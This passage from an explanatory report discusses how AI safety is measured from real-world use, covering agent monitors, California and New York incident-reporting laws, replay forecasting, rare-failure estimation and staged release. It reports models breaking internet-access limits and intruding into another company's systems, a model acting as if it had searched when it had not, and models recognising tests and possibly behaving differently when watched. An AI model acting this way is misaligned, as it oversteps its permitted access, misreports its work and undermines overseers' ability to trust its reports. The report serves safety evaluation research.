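Researchers can also compare a person's chatbot use just before a suicide attempt with the same person's use some weeks earlier. This case-crossover design removes the effect of anything stable about the person, such as age or a long-standing illness. But it can't easily separate cause from effect, because getting worse may itself lead someone to use the chatbot more.

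### Watching agents at work

Agents can do damage directly, for example by deleting files or leaking data, so it is often easier to establish what damage they caused. Noticing the damage is difficult, because a company's agents may take far more actions than its staff could review. Developers therefore use automated monitors to search the agents' logs for misbehaviour.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators check whether monitors cover the agents' important activity, whether they reliably flag harmful actions, and whether staff follow up on the alarms. Without that information, a record without alarms means little. If monitors cover 80 percent of an agent's activity and flag half of the harmful actions in that activity, they would catch 40 percent of all harmful actions. By the rule of three, a month without alarms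 would be consistent with a rate of up to 3 alarms a month, and so with up to about 7.5 harmful actions a month.

Testers can measure how much a monitor catches by misbehaving on purpose. In March 2026 a staff member from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitors and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Deliberate tests can produce in weeks failures that might take years to occur naturally. However, a monitor that catches 45 of 50 staged attempts may do worse against misbehavior the testers didn't think of.

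In 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally got around limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the models had behaved. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

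Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators this kind of access. That access would help with the part of Lin and colleagues' evaluation contract on who controls the data, though a company could still choose how much activity its monitors cover.

### What the reporting laws collect

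California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but neither law is likely to produce incident rates.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that results in death or injury
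- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one incident that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, but not how much the model was used.

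The threshold for harm is very high. One person's suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot would ordinarily fall outside all four categories, and so would thousands of separate suicides unless they counted as a single incident.

The reports are also exempt from California's public records law. Developers and members of the public submit them through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. From January 2027 the state must publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and leaves out names. If the summary reported two incidents one year and four the next, readers could not tell whether models had become more dangerous, more widely used or better monitored.

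New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

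Like the Standing General Order for cars, these laws could work as an early warning. Regulators would learn something important from a single credible report of a model deceiving its developer, even if they couldn't calculate a rate. But Mengesha and colleagues note that the laws leave most AI systems outside any reporting scheme.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

All the evidence so far comes from models already in use. OpenAI has also tried to forecast a new model's behaviour before release by replaying conversations that people had with an older one (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The researchers take a random sample of real conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A language model grader then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour,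 and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks the model's replies to real users.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. For types of banned content, it was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a standard test built from prompts that had caused trouble before.

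For the GPT-5.4 model, however, replaying conversations did no better on average than the much simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, but in only 3 of the 9 where it didn't. Developers may still prefer replaying conversations, because they can't use the simpler forecast to predict changes.

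The worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments. They calculate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the environments had matched perfectly.

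These results show how well the method predicts the rate the grader will measure, which may differ from the true rate. If the grader wrongly flags 50 of every 100,000 replies and the true rate doubles from 1 to 2 per 100,000, the grader's figure would rise only from 51 to 52. A forecast of 51 would look almost perfect but miss the doubling.

The sample also leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a related limit on replaying an agent's past work, because the log omits jobs the system rejected before they entered the queue. People may also ask a more capable model to do things they never asked of the old one.

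Agents are harder to replay because their actions change things outside the conversation. Running an unreleased agent on real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to imitate the responses of files, websites and other tools, and tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. With only basic information, the imitation fooled a judge 11.6 percent of the time. When the imitating model could also use the original code and records of earlier tool responses, this rose to 49.5 percent, about the rate expected if the judge were guessing. The judge was based on the same model that produced the imitation, so a different judge might do better.

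People outside OpenAI can use WildChat, a public collection of older chats, without the company's permission. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are still accurate enough to separate common misbehaviours from rare ones.

### Estimating what is too rare to see

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. At a billion conversations a day, it would happen 100 times a day. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate rates too low to observe directly.

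A language model's replies are partly random, so a request it usually refuses may occasionally succeed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. With one reply per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them. After 10,000 replies to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent.

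If the automated judge wrongly flagged just 1 harmless reply in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would appear to produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, even with a perfectly safe model. The judge's actual error rate was probably lower, because the safest of the five models reached only 18 percent. Unless the judge makes more mistakes with some models than others, its errors can't explain most of Llama's 74 percent.

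Generating 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduce it with importance sampling. They generate replies from a version of the model that they have deliberately made less safe by altering its internal activity, then weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

For example, suppose the original model gives a particular harmful reply 1 time in 10,000 and the altered one gives it 1 time in 10. Each time the altered model gives the reply, it gets a weight of 1/1,000. In 500 tries, this happens about 50 times, so the estimated rate for the original model is (50 × 1/1,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which is correct. In 500 tries with the original model, the reply would not appear at all 95 percent of the time. In their experiments, this method matched ordinary sampling with one-tenth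 to one-twentieth as many replies.

Small changes in a request's wording could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so besides the risk of one request, a developer needs to know how high the risk might be for the riskiest request among millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this from the pattern among the riskiest requests in a small sample.

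They found that the highest risk tends to grow in a regular way with the number of requests. If Q is the probability of a harmful reply to the riskiest request expected among n, then −log₁₀ Q falls by the same proportion each time n is multiplied by ten. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests gets a harmful reply 1 time in 10⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 gets one 1 time in 10⁴. Then −log₁₀ Q has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, it will fall to 2.67 for 10,000 requests and to 1.78 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would get a harmful reply about 1 time in 60.

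Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but without the forecast a developer might have seen 900 refusals and concluded that the risk was negligible.

The method assumes that later requests resemble earlier ones. It doesn't cover attackers who learn from each refusal, or new tools that make new kinds of harm possible.

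### Models that behave differently when observed

A language model may respond to signs that someone is testing it, just as a driver may slow down for a speed camera.

Models can often recognize tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own earlier work as tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9 percent of records from every type of standard test as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations. The model mentioned the oversight process in its written reasoning in 62 to 76 percent of cases in tests for scheming and for cheating on tasks, and in 0.12 percent of cases in real traffic. Good test results are less convincing when a model can recognize the test, although recognizing it doesn't mean the model will behave differently.

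Replayed conversations had rates close to those of real traffic, which is a strong argument for using them. Data from real use is better still, but a model might behave well in ordinary conversations and badly only when the stakes are high or nobody seems to be watching.

In the Bayesian terms used earlier for cars, a record can change an evaluator's confidence only if a safe system and a dangerous one would probably leave different records. A dangerous model that behaved perfectly whenever someone could see it would leave the same clean record as a safe one. An evaluator who was 90 percent confident that a model was safe would then still be 90 percent confident after a billion clean conversations.

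That is an extreme case, since the model would have to detect observation almost perfectly. Suppose it had 5,000 chances to misbehave while observed, and each time it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to detect the observation. It would then have less than a 1 percent chance of never misbehaving in front of the monitors. A long record without misbehavior is therefore good evidence against a deceptive model that makes such errors, provided that the monitors would notice the misbehavior.

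This reasoning is much less reassuring when the stakes are high. A model may have had millions of conversations about recipes and spreadsheets but very few real opportunities to do something catastrophic, and only those count as exposure for that kind of harm. Developers can't safely create real opportunities. They can stage them, but the model may recognize them as tests.

### Releasing a model in stages

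Gradual deployment is the usual compromise between testing and full release. In a shadow deployment, the new model runs alongside the old one on real requests, but nobody acts on its output. A canary deployment then gives the new model a small share of the real work, which engineers increase if the results are good. *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026) recommends both for machine-learning systems in general, because they limit how many people early failures affect.

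Staged release can also produce better evidence than a full launch. If the company chooses at random which users get the new model first, differences between the groups are due to the model or to chance. The company can also compare the groups over the same weeks, so a change in the news or the school year affects both.

The main weakness is scale. Jones and colleagues warn that a model may seem safe in a small trial and still fail among billions of requests. By the rule of three, a first stage without a harmful event can't rule out a rate that would produce 30 events in a second stage ten times as large. This holds for a first stage of a thousand conversations or a billion, because only the ratio between the stages matters. If use only doubled at each stage, the figure would be 6 events.

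Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. A company can tolerate 30 rude replies, apologize and fix the model, but it can't take the same approach to an event that might kill thousands of people, because even one would be a disaster.

The first users may also be unrepresentative of later ones. Volunteers for a trial are probably more experienced, and criminals may wait until a model is widely available. An early failure may affect people who did not agree to take part, particularly when an agent acts on other people's systems. Developers often update models between stages, so some evidence from one stage may not apply to the next.

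These are good reasons not to rely on staged release alone, but releasing everything at once would expose more people and produce no earlier warning. For the most severe harms, the evidence has to come from deliberate tests and from limits on what the model can do, because even the first stage of real use may be too dangerous.
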